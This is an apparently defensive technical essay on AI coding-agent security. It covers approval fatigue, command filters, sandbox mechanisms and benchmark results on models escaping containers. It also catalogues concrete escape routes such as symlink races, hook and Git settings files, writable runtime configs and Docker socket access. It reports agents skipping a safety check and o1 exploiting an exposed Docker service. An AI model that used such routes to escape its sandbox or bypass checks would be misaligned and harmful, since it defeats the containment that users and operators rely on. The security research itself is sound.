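Prompt fatigue also affects which permissions people save. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "always allow" to dismiss prompts and only three read prompts carefully. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule permitting some shell commands by June 2026. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for whole interpreters, which allow nearly as much. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

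*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and not always trust or carelessness. Experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Some of them may have shifted their attention from individual prompts to the agent's overall progress. Watching overall progress helps with mistakes that develop slowly, but it comes too late to stop an immediate deletion.

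With fewer prompts, people could give each one more attention. In simulations with artificial approvers, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the important actions. Flooding an approver with requests succeeded every time in one set of trials with no limit on requests, and 45% to 60% of the time under most designs with a limit. Narrower permissions are another remedy. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limits each "always allow" to a boundary such as one folder, rather than a whole tool. Participants used the option more often, but each use granted less access.

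Automated reviewers also make mistakes, though not from fatigue. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed cases where the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic says its automatic mode is not a substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure, but the company's August experiment suggests such review is rare when prompts are frequent.

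### Accidents and adversaries

Filters are most useful against accidents. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. A sandbox would not have prevented either action if the task required access to the project or the database. A filter can let the agent list branches but require approval before it deletes any. Simple rules like this add almost no overhead.

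An agent with no hostile instructions can still find a gap in a filter because it is trying to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is often what the user wants. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. When Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action, it tells the agent not to work around the block and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

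A filter offers much weaker protection against an adversary, who can keep trying different wordings and needs only one that the filter parses incorrectly. OpenClaw describes its approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts for strong boundaries. According to Docker, Cursor, another coding agent, calls its list of permitted commands best-effort. Docker also reports that the security company Pillar wants the industry to abandon such lists and give agents full command execution inside an isolated environment. Docker sells isolation software, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

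Pillar's proposal is sound advice for anyone who would otherwise rely on a filter alone. But a filter is still useful alongside isolation, because a sandbox does not stop harmful actions that its rules allow. OpenClaw's approvals do not cover those actions, since they apply only to commands that run on the host. An operator who turns on the sandbox can still use a short allowlist for the few commands that must run outside it.

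## What separates the agent's commands from the host

Isolation limits what a command can reach while it runs, so it can still protect the host when a command filter lets a harmful command through. Most isolation depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and the network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls, for example to open a file.

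The mechanisms below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. They differ mainly in how much the command shares with the host. A flaw in any shared part can let the command escape the sandbox.

| Mechanism | What enforces the limits | What the command shares with the host | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | A library inside the runtime's own program | The program's process, memory and interpreter | One shared object or overlooked function |
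| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly engine | The process, and any functions the program supplies | The engine or a supplied function |
| Kernel rules on a process | The host's kernel | The kernel and whatever the rules allow | The kernel, or a rule that is too broad |
| Container | The host's kernel, set up by a container program | The kernel and any shared folders | The kernel, the container program or its settings |
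| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel running as an ordinary program | A small part of the host's kernel | The substitute kernel, and usually the host's kernel too |
| Virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor | Hardware, virtual devices and any shared folders | The hypervisor or a virtual device |

### Language-level sandboxes and shared objects

A language-level sandbox runs the agent's code in the same process as the program it is supposed to protect. It removes or replaces dangerous functions, such as those that open files. Hugging Face's open-source agent library, smolagents, includes a restricted Python interpreter of this kind.

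Language-level sandboxes start almost instantly and need no administrator rights, but they can confine only code written in their own language. A shell command starts a separate program that the sandbox library does not control, so a runtime with a shell tool needs another mechanism to confine that program.

In January and February 2026, advisories described three escapes from enclave-vm, an open-source JavaScript library for running code that agents write. The recurring cause of escapes from sandboxes like this is an object that the sandboxed code shares with the surrounding program. A JavaScript object links to the objects it inherits from, and those links can lead back to the environment that created it. If the surrounding program passes in one of its own objects, code in the sandbox may be able to reach functions that still have the program's full rights. enclave-vm relies on removing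 the names of dangerous functions to make them unreachable, but the shared object provides another route to them.

This keeps happening because a useful sandbox has to exchange data and objects with the program around it. The agent's code needs results from tools, and when a tool fails, the surrounding program may pass in an error object it created. The sandbox's developer has to find every such exchange, including those the language performs automatically. It is safer to send only plain text or copied data across the boundary and build new objects from it inside the sandbox.

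Terrarium, a Python sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had a similar escape vulnerability, CVE-2026-5752. The project had no maintainer to fix it, so anyone still using Terrarium has to replace it or confine the whole program with a stronger mechanism.

### WebAssembly

Terrarium ran its Python interpreter in WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that an engine can run in isolation. The escape used the JavaScript objects around the interpreter and did not require a flaw in WebAssembly.

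A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, and the engine prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else in the process. It cannot open a file or contact a server unless the surrounding program supplies a function for that. An escape therefore requires either a flaw in the engine or a supplied function that does more than its author intended.

IronClaw runs its directly called tools this way. A weather tool, for example, could receive one function that fetches pages from a listed forecast service and no function for reading files. Ordinary command-line programs must be compiled for WebAssembly before they can run in it, so WebAssembly suits a runtime's built-in tools better than its shell.

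### Kernel rules on a process

The kernel can restrict an ordinary process and any process it starts. It checks the program's actual request to open a file, so the wording of the command does not matter.

On Linux, seccomp filters system calls based on which call a program makes and the simple values passed with it, but it cannot read the file name that a call points to. It works well for removing whole abilities, such as loading code into the kernel, but not for limiting a command to one folder. Landlock, another Linux feature, can impose that limit with rules based on a file's location. A process applies the rules to itself, its child processes inherit them, and none of them can loosen the rules. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS, using a profile that lists what a process may read, write and contact.

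Many coding agents use these features. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenAI's open-source Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and reduced-rights tokens on Windows. On Linux it uses Bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with a restricted view of the system, and keeps Landlock as an older fallback. Google's Gemini CLI also supports Bubblewrap and Seatbelt. Among other open-source agents, as of July 2026, Hermes applied no operating-system isolation to commands it ran locally, and Mistral Vibe had no sandbox.

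A restricted process still uses the host's kernel directly, so a kernel flaw that it can trigger through a permitted system call may remove every restriction. Overly broad rules can expose data even without a kernel flaw, since a command allowed to read the whole home directory can read any credentials stored there.

### Containers

A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give its processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. Control groups limit their memory and processor time. The container program also removes special privileges and usually adds a seccomp filter. Like OpenClaw, the small open-source coding agent mini-SWE-agent can run commands in Docker containers.

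Because a container shares the host's kernel, most kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger also threaten the host from inside a container. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks some routes, but it has to let a wide range of software work. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 361 system calls that the filter permits unconditionally, and about 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 2026. Many of those vulnerabilities would be useless to an attacker in a container, but the total shows how much code a container relies on.

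Flaws in the program that sets up the container can also allow escapes to the host. Docker uses runc for this, and three such flaws in runc were published on 5 November 2025. They involved races while runc was preparing the container's file system. runc relied on a path still leading to the same place when it was used, which is the same kind of mistake as approving a command that can change before it runs. Version 1.3.3 of runc fixes the flaws, and Docker Engine has included it since version 29.0.0.

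Settings matter as much as the code. A container with the wrong options may have almost the same access as the host.

### User-space kernels and virtual machines

A user-space kernel sits between a command and the host's kernel. In gVisor, Google's open-source version, a program called the Sentry receives the command's system calls and handles most of them itself. A seccomp filter limits the Sentry to 84 of the host's system calls. An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry usually still has to get past that filter or find an exploitable flaw in the host kernel. Gemini CLI supports gVisor on Linux. Some software does not work under gVisor because the Sentry lacks certain kernel features.

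A virtual machine runs a guest operating system with its own kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program called a hypervisor provides virtual disks, network cards and other devices. A command that takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices, or use access that the host has already given the guest.

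MicroVMs are virtual machines with few virtual devices, which makes them quicker to start and leaves less code to attack. Amazon's open-source Firecracker is one of the best known. Hermes can send commands to several outside environments, including some virtual machines. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible.

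### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

Sharing files with a virtual machine can undo its protection, as it did with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's proprietary agent for office work. When Cowork runs locally on a Mac, it executes commands in a Linux virtual machine. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that after researchers at the security company Accomplish AI gave the agent access to one folder, it could read and change files elsewhere on the Mac.

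Claude Cowork's virtual machine had the Mac's whole disk mounted, although the user had shared only one folder. Permissions within the virtual machine kept the agent out of the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights. The agent could then bypass those permissions and access cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

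A virtual machine is meant to protect the host even if the agent gains administrator rights in the guest, but this design assumed that would never happen. Because the Mac's whole disk was mounted in the guest, an attacker could use a guest kernel flaw to reach the Mac's files without breaking the hypervisor. The files had little more protection than a container would have given them.

Updating the guest's kernel closes this flaw, CVE-2026-46331, but another could have the same effect as long as the disk stays mounted. A lasting fix is to mount only the folder the user has chosen. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Anthropic responded differently, by making cloud execution the default for Cowork. That keeps the agent's commands away from the Mac's disk. People who still run Cowork locally have to tighten their own configuration.

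Two other reports about Cowork describe attacks that start on the host. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Armadin ran commands with administrator rights inside the virtual machine on Windows and used a second flaw to remove the machine's network restrictions. Anthropic declined to treat this as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Such an attacker usually has access to the user's files already, so Armadin's work is weak evidence that the agent could escape the virtual machine. It does show that malware on the host may be able to remove the sandbox's network limits.

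The other report, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, concerns the file containing the virtual machine's operating system on a Mac. Before starting the virtual machine, Cowork checked that the file existed and had the right version marker, but did not check its contents. A program already running under the user's account could alter the file, and the changes would take effect each time Cowork started. Verifying the contents at every start would prevent this.

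### Five sandboxes compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish the isolation engine from the product built around it. In May 2026, they examined five products with default settings on one Linux machine. Their threat model is a single operator who runs hostile code on a trusted machine.

They measured attack surface, information leakage and the scope for adding protections by running probes and inspecting live processes and source code. They used public records for published flaws, patch speed and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find errors). They did not try to break out of any sandbox or combine the measures into one score.

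| | arrakis | e2b | microsandbox | gVisor | daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | MicroVM | MicroVM | MicroVM | User-space kernel | Container |
| Engine | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Probes that revealed host details, of 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Protections an operator cannot add, of 6 tested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
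| Engine flaws published in two years | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Flaws that could contribute to an escape | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Engine version in the product | Unchanged for 471 days | Unchanged for 399 days (self-hosted) | Current | Current | Current |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Tests compiled but not run | None | None | Continuous | Two narrow tests |

The attack-surface probes ran inside each sandbox, where a microVM's system calls go to its own kernel and a container's go to the host's. Microsandbox and daytona both scored 11 in the attack-surface row, but the same kernel flaw would endanger the guest in microsandbox and the host in daytona.

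Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel while the sandboxes ran a trivial command. They counted 5 different calls from arrakis, 13 from e2b, 22 from microsandbox, 33 from gVisor and 57 from daytona.

The information a sandbox leaks about its host also depends on the type of isolation. Daytona revealed the host's processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers, mostly because it shares the host's kernel. These details help an attacker identify the machine and look for suitable flaws, but revealing them is not an escape. The only leak in arrakis comes from a setting that the operator can change.

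Daytona's result on added protections applies less to containers in general because its code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which disables or blocks four of the five protections. A container with Docker's normal restrictions would do better. The study's findings here are also more tentative than they appear in its table of verdicts, because the researchers usually inferred from source code that an operator could add a protection, without testing whether the product would still work.

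Counts of published flaws partly reflect how hard people have looked. Libkrun is the clearest example. It has no published flaws, but it also has no public fuzzing or published security study, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking. The microVM flaws still show that stronger isolation can fail. Firecracker could write outside the memory reserved for a virtual device, and a separate flaw in its setup program could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk code could continue to use memory after releasing it. The study calls the Firecracker flaws the first of their type, although its history lists a potential escape before 2021.

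The speed at which products adopted fixes varied far more than the speed at which engines released them. Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker released fixes on the day they disclosed each flaw. But arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, and it still lacked the fix for one serious flaw at least 90 days after that fix came out. The self-hosted version of e2b had gone at least 44 days without a Firecracker fix. gVisor usually fixes flaws without announcing them and discloses them later, so users who kept up to date had recent fixes 165 to 458 days before the public notice. A product that runs an outdated version of a strong engine may therefore be a worse choice than one that keeps a weaker engine patched.

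Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing tests, one of which covers the virtual disk code that contained the memory flaw. The project's automatic checks compiled the tests but did not run them. Running them might have exposed the flaw, which an outside researcher instead found by hand.

gVisor was the only product that met the study's standard for resisting escapes without reservations. That standard requires no published escape flaws during the two years, along with continuous fuzzing or a tight limit on system calls. It gives a lot of weight to the public record and less to the advantage of a separate guest kernel, so it does not establish that gVisor is stronger than a well-maintained microVM. The study also leaves out language-level sandboxes, WebAssembly and kernel rules on ordinary processes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov plan a second part on how the products are configured, including their network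 controls and handling of secrets, but it does not appear to have come out by early October 2026.

### Can a model find its own way out?

Agents that look for a way around a filter may also look for a way out of a sandbox. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model, during a security test, found a Docker service exposed by mistake and used it to read protected files.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether AI models can escape from containers. Each of its 18 scenarios puts a model in a container with a deliberate weakness and instructs it to escape and read a file outside it, without identifying the weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape does not expose the researchers' own systems. Eight scenarios involve the container program and its settings, six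 involve the kernel, and four involve orchestration software, which manages groups of containers.

In the first results, from March 2026, each model had five attempts at every scenario. Large models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations, such as a privileged container or access to the Docker service. On medium-difficulty scenarios, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any scenario at the two hardest of the five levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

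Those results were soon out of date. Marchand and colleagues updated the paper after testing newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. The update compares this with Opus 4.5's success in 56% of individual attempts, which exaggerates the improvement because a model needs only one success in five tries to solve a scenario. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, which implies a success rate of about 84% over 90 attempts. It was also allowed to process 40 times as much text as the original limit, so the model itself may not account for the whole improvement.

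In all 14 failures, the model crashed its own sandbox during an attempt and could not continue. Someone would probably notice a crash in a real deployment, though this is perhaps less likely on an unmonitored home computer.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for GPT-5, and the researchers suggest that later training may have weakened its skills. But in their transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full allowance in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal. Some of the difference may therefore come from reluctance rather than lack of ability, and a sandbox should not depend on a model's reluctance.

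The benchmark does not measure how often a model would escape from an up-to-date, carefully configured container, because the researchers put a known weakness into every scenario and no one was watching for attacks or trying to stop them. It also does not test escapes from gVisor or a microVM. During development, however, models found four unintended escape routes, including default login details for the surrounding virtual machine. The researchers changed the login settings and removed unnecessary kernel features. Professional sandbox designers had left these gaps, so an ordinary user is likely to leave more.

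Careful configuration and timely updates would fix most of the weaknesses in the benchmark, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a container alone. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it. An OpenClaw user can do this by running the whole runtime, including the Gateway, in a virtual machine that shares only the necessary folders with the host, and turning on the Docker sandbox inside it.

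## Files that cross the boundary, and host programs that act on them

An agent that could change nothing outside its sandbox would be useless for most work. A forecast spreadsheet has to end up where its owner can open it, and a coding agent has to edit the project it is working on. The sandbox and the host therefore share a folder, called the workspace. Commands in the sandbox write to it, and programs on the host read from it. Files can cross the boundary this way even if the sandbox is a virtual machine that shares only this folder with the host.

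The runtime is often one of the host programs that act on files crossing the sandbox boundary. According to *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), coding agents usually sandbox only the shell tool and run the tools for reading, writing and deleting files on the host with the user's full rights. Only the runtime's own code keeps those file tools inside the workspace.

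A misleading path can take a file tool outside the workspace. Even if every write stays inside the workspace, a trusted program on the host can later run a file the agent wrote there or act on its contents.

### Checking where a path leads

Suppose Ana's agent may work only in her forecast folder:

```
/home/ana/
├── accounts/
│   └── household.csv
└── forecast/                      (the workspace)
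    ├── week.csv
    └── archive -> /home/ana/accounts
```

The entry `archive` is a symbolic link, which redirects any program that opens it to another location. A check on the written path only compares text, so `/home/ana/forecast/archive/household.csv` passes because it begins with the workspace's location, but a program that opens this path gets the household accounts.

A sandboxed command cannot follow the link if its container has no `/home/ana/accounts`, but a file tool on the host can. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that the command can create such a link and the file tool cannot. The flaw therefore depends on both the command and the file tool.

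The obvious repair is to resolve any links in the path and check the real location. The path above then becomes `/home/ana/accounts/household.csv` and fails the check. But the usual function for resolving a path returns an error if the file doesn't exist yet, as when an agent is creating it. According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, most agents handled this error by checking the unresolved path instead, so a link could let the agent create new files outside the workspace. A check that fails closed would resolve the nearest existing parent folder and refuse the path if that folder is outside the workspace.

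Resolving links is also unsafe if the agent controls what the runtime resolves. Claude Code built new sandbox rules for each command and resolved the list of writable folders each time. It did not check that each name still led to the intended folder, so if the agent had put a link there, the next command's rules could allow writes to far more of the disk. The list should contain only locations that the agent cannot replace.

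Other checks failed because one file can have several names. macOS and Windows normally ignore case in file names, and Windows also keeps short alternative names for old programs. Checks that compare exact text miss these variants. Some macOS sandbox rules blocked writing to a protected settings file but not renaming the folder that contained it, on the mistaken assumption that only a write can change what is found at a path.

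Ashkenazi and Tsukerman report 43 file-system flaws in 15 products, although their per-product figures add up to 42. They count another 13 sandbox escapes in five products. The findings show that different developers made the same few mistakes, but the totals come from a deliberate search and don't measure how often an attack would succeed in practice.

### Changes between the check and the use

A path can pass a correct check and lead somewhere else by the time it is used. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026), from a company that sells security tools for developers, describes such a race condition in OpenClaw. The runtime checked each part of a path and rejected the path if any part was a link. It then passed the path to ordinary file functions, which looked it up again and followed links. In Ana's folder, `archive` could be an ordinary folder during the check and a link when the file tool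 opened it.

Snyk's test exploited this race successfully about 25% of the time. The flaw affected the tools for reading, writing and editing files, applying patches and loading images, and the code that chose the folder where a command would run. OpenClaw can hide the agent's normal folder from the sandbox or make it read-only, but this setting did not help because the file tools were working on the host.

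Another check just before opening the file would shorten the interval between check and use but not remove it. Snyk recommends opening the path by handle. A handle is the operating system's reference to a file or folder that a program has opened, and it stays attached even if somebody renames the file or folder. The program opens the workspace, uses that handle to open the next folder, and continues to the file, refusing links at every step, so that the check and the use become one operation.

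Opening files by handle needs a system call that Node.js, which OpenClaw runs on, doesn't offer. Snyk's researchers therefore moved the file operations into the Docker container, where the kernel follows every link within the container's own view of the disk. Ana's accounts aren't mounted there, so a link can't reach them, no matter when it appears. Snyk calls opening by handle the only completely secure method, but its own fix suggests that relying on the kernel to keep file operations within the mount can also work. This requires a narrow mount, and Claude Cowork's mount covered the whole disk.

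A path check also protects only the tools that use it. OpenClaw has an optional setting that restricts file tools to the workspace. OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026) records that the feature that loads images mentioned in a prompt ignored this setting. The model could then receive images from folders outside the workspace. The container could not prevent this because those folders were mounted in it. Version 2026.2.24 fixed the flaw.

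### Copying files in and out

A runtime can also give the sandbox a copy of the workspace and copy the results back afterwards, so the agent can't touch the originals while it works. But the program that copies the results back runs on the host and has to process a folder whose contents the agent chose.

If that program follows the `archive` link while reading the results, it may copy Ana's accounts into them. If the destination folder contains a similar link, the program may write a copied file among the accounts. Checking the whole results folder before copying it brings the race back if commands in the sandbox are still running.

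OpenClaw had a related flaw in the other direction, when it copied skills into the sandbox's workspace. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xw4p-pw82-hqr7* (2026), the copying code could write outside that workspace, anywhere the user's account could write. This was a path traversal, in which part of a path, such as `..` (the parent folder), leads out of the intended folder. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it.

A safer design stops the sandbox's commands before copying, accepts only ordinary files and folders, and opens the destination by handle. It therefore refuses links, even though some projects legitimately contain them. Even a flawless copy delivers every file the agent wrote, including files that control what programs on the host do.

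### Files that host programs run or obey

Some files in a software project can make other programs run commands. An editor's settings file may name a program to run when the folder opens. Git, the standard program for recording changes to a project, can run commands called hooks at certain events. People used to write and review these files themselves, but an agent allowed to write anywhere in the workspace can also write them.

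Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report what the security company Pillar found when it examined four coding agents over several months. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, while Cursor and Google's Antigravity are proprietary. The seven findings were:

| Product | What the product wrongly trusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python program in the workspace | Fixed |
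| Cursor | Git settings stored under an unusual folder name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook file in Claude Code's format | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command with a harmless name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Access to Docker's local service | Fixed in Cursor; other replies differ |
| Antigravity | macOS features that its sandbox left open | Downgraded by Google |
| Antigravity | An editor-tasks file | Downgraded by Google |

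Cohen and colleagues sort these seven flaws into four classes: sandboxes that block only a list of known dangers, workspace settings that amount to code, commands considered safe because of their names, and powerful local services outside the sandbox. They say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. That description clearly fits four of the seven. The flaws involving Docker, the macOS features and the harmless-looking Git command depended on what the agent could reach or run.

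The Python finding involves an extension included with Cursor that looks for Python installations in a project and starts each one to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox, so it would run whatever program the agent had put in an installation. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that blocking the usual folder names would not have helped, because the extension recognizes an installation by the files in it. He recommends turning off the automatic search or stopping the sandbox from creating those files.

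Cursor did have a rule against changing Git's settings, which can name a helper program for Git to run. But the rule protected only the usual location, `.git/config`, and Git can keep its settings in a folder with another name. Cursor's Git extension, also outside the sandbox, automatically examined any new project and could start the helper. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) proposes that the sandbox protect the settings wherever Git keeps them, and that the editor not run helpers from a project that an agent has just created.

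For compatibility, Cursor accepted hook files in Claude Code's format, including a hook that runs a command when the agent finishes its turn. The agent could write such a file, and Cursor then ran the command on the host without the approval that a shell command would need. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, recommends an approval prompt that shows the command and the file it came from, or, better, running hooks in the agent's sandbox. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and published it as CVE-2026-48124.

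Antigravity blocked its file tools from writing to Git's folder and to several sensitive names in the editor's settings folder. It did not block writes to the file that defines editor tasks, which can run when a project opens. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, argues that adding this file to the denylist would still leave any other file the list omits unprotected. He thinks a list of permitted files would be better but hard to maintain, and that the editor should stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote.

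His argument is convincing for an editor's maker, who controls both the agent and the program that runs the tasks. The developers of a small open-source runtime can't control which editor their users open afterwards, but they can still protect the best-known files and tell the user when an agent changes one.

The same group's Codex finding is partly a command-filter problem. Codex let a Git command run because its name suggests that it only displays information, but some of its options have other effects. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman explain that such a mistake can lead to a sandbox escape because commands on a permitted list usually run outside the sandbox.

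Docker's local service can do things on the host that the sandbox forbids the agent to do. All three products let the agent reach that service, so the agent did not need a file to get around the sandbox. The fix is to block access to the service unless the task requires it. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) links this access to Antigravity's Mac sandbox, which allowed everything except what it explicitly blocked.

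The file-based cases meet the definition used for sandbox escapes, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and this caused a command to run on the host, which the rules did not allow.

### When the runtime itself obeys the file

Sometimes the host program that acts on the file is the agent runtime itself. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber examined several coding tools for the security company Cymulate and published detailed findings on three in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (April 2026). In all three, sandboxed commands or the model's file tool could write settings that the runtime would load outside the sandbox the next time it started. The researchers call this a configuration-based sandbox escape.

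Claude Code on Linux protected its project settings file by mounting it read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have that file. Its folder was writable, so the agent could create the file with a hook that Claude Code would run the next time it started on the host. Anthropic received the report on 5 January 2026 and released a fix, version 2.1.2, by 21 January. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting the location whether or not the file exists, for example by putting an empty placeholder there.

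Gemini CLI mounted the user's main settings folder into its container with write access. A change made during one project could therefore affect every later run, on any project, before the sandbox started. The folder also held the user's Google login token. On Windows, Gemini CLI also searched the current folder before the system's own folders for the program that starts its container, so a project file with the right name could run on the host in its place. The fixes are to keep the settings folder out of the container, or at least mount it read-only, and to start system programs by their full path.

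If a project had no settings folder, Codex's file-editing tool could create one without asking. One setting in that folder names a command for desktop notifications, and Codex ran that command outside the sandbox. A user who checked the configuration would still have seen that the sandbox was on. Kalendarov and colleagues say the runtime has to protect the settings folder from every tool in a sandboxed session, even if the folder does not exist yet.

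Claude Code and Codex had nearly the same flaw as the path checks that accepted missing files. Their developers protected files that already existed but overlooked that the agent could create the missing ones.

A later group of findings involves settings that arrive with a project. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* reports that the security company Manifold found eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, including the open-source Goose and Qwen Code. On starting, each agent ran Git to check the project's state, and Git could run a helper named in the project's settings, outside the sandbox and before the user had typed anything. Four of the flaws had no patch when Manifold published them on 1 September 2026. *GitSpawn* and Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* disagree about whether Codex was among the unpatched products.

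An ordinary download through Git does not copy these settings, so the danger arises only when a project arrives as a complete folder, perhaps in a zip file or on a shared drive. Anyone who receives a project this way can inspect its Git settings before starting an agent. Manifold advises developers to switch off such helpers whenever an agent calls Git in the background.

### Reports that vendors declined to fix

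Google did not patch the two Antigravity findings, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google accepted them as valid but lowered their priority because they were "difficult to exploit", requiring social engineering or a user who trusts a project containing an injection. The tasks file also does nothing until the user reopens the project. These conditions make an attack less likely, but people often open unfamiliar projects and restart editors, and a sandbox is mainly for cases where the model has already followed the wrong instructions.

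Google acknowledged Cymulate's report on Gemini CLI on 7 January 2026. By 7 April it had neither released a fix nor said whether it accepted the findings, so Kalendarov and colleagues published them.

OpenAI closed the Codex settings report as "informational", a label for reports that need no security fix, because prompt injection was out of scope and changes to the settings file required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that injection was only how the attack began, and that no approval prompt appeared when the folder was missing. They say their recording shows this and that OpenAI did not answer. The scope objection is weak because OpenAI patched Pillar's Git finding in Codex and paid a high-severity bounty for it, although an attack using that flaw would also normally begin with a misled model. Both reports would qualify under OpenClaw's policy, which covers prompt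 injection that gets past a sandbox.

Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding simply as fixed. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Cursor patched it, OpenAI again called it informational, and Gemini CLI's documentation describes the access as intended. Someone who reads only Pillar's table could wrongly conclude that all three products now block the access.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes an earlier flaw that Manifold found in Cursor's command-line agent. A downloaded project could run commands outside the sandbox before the user had agreed to trust it. Cursor fixed the flaw three days after Manifold reported it, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

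Pillar sells a product that monitors which host programs read files that an agent wrote, and Cymulate sells one that simulates the attacks. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about their broader claims, such as Cymulate's claim that the flaws nullify the isolation model. The evidence that the flaws exist is strong, since the researchers reproduced them and several vendors issued fixes.

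### Protection by default

Open-source tools differ in how well they protect these files by default. Neither Codex nor Gemini CLI fully protected its own settings in Cymulate's tests, whereas NemoClaw's container prevents changes to its settings. OpenClaw's sandbox hides the agent's normal working folder by default, so files the agent writes are less likely to end up in a project the user opens in an editor.

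Protecting the runtime's settings does not automatically protect those of Git or an editor. For instance, a user who turns on OpenClaw's write access to a real project lets the agent change any file in it that other programs act on.

Kalendarov and colleagues also advise running the whole agent in a separate container or virtual machine, but this does not stop an editor on the host from acting on a file in the shared project. To prevent that, the user has to open the project inside the same container or virtual machine, or review the agent's changes before any program on the host opens the folder. The review has to include hidden files, because Git and most editors keep their settings in folders whose names begin with a dot, which file managers on macOS and Linux normally don't show.

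## Settings and control interfaces reachable from inside

A sandbox, whether a plain container or a virtual machine, cannot confine a process that can change the sandbox's rules. Ana's container protects the household accounts by hiding them from the agent, which works only while the agent cannot add the `accounts` folder to the container's settings.

Suwansathit and colleagues find that attackers seeking more privileges in agent runtimes often rewrite the stored policy that governs what the agent may execute. In ordinary software, attackers usually gain privileges by exploiting a memory error or a kernel flaw.

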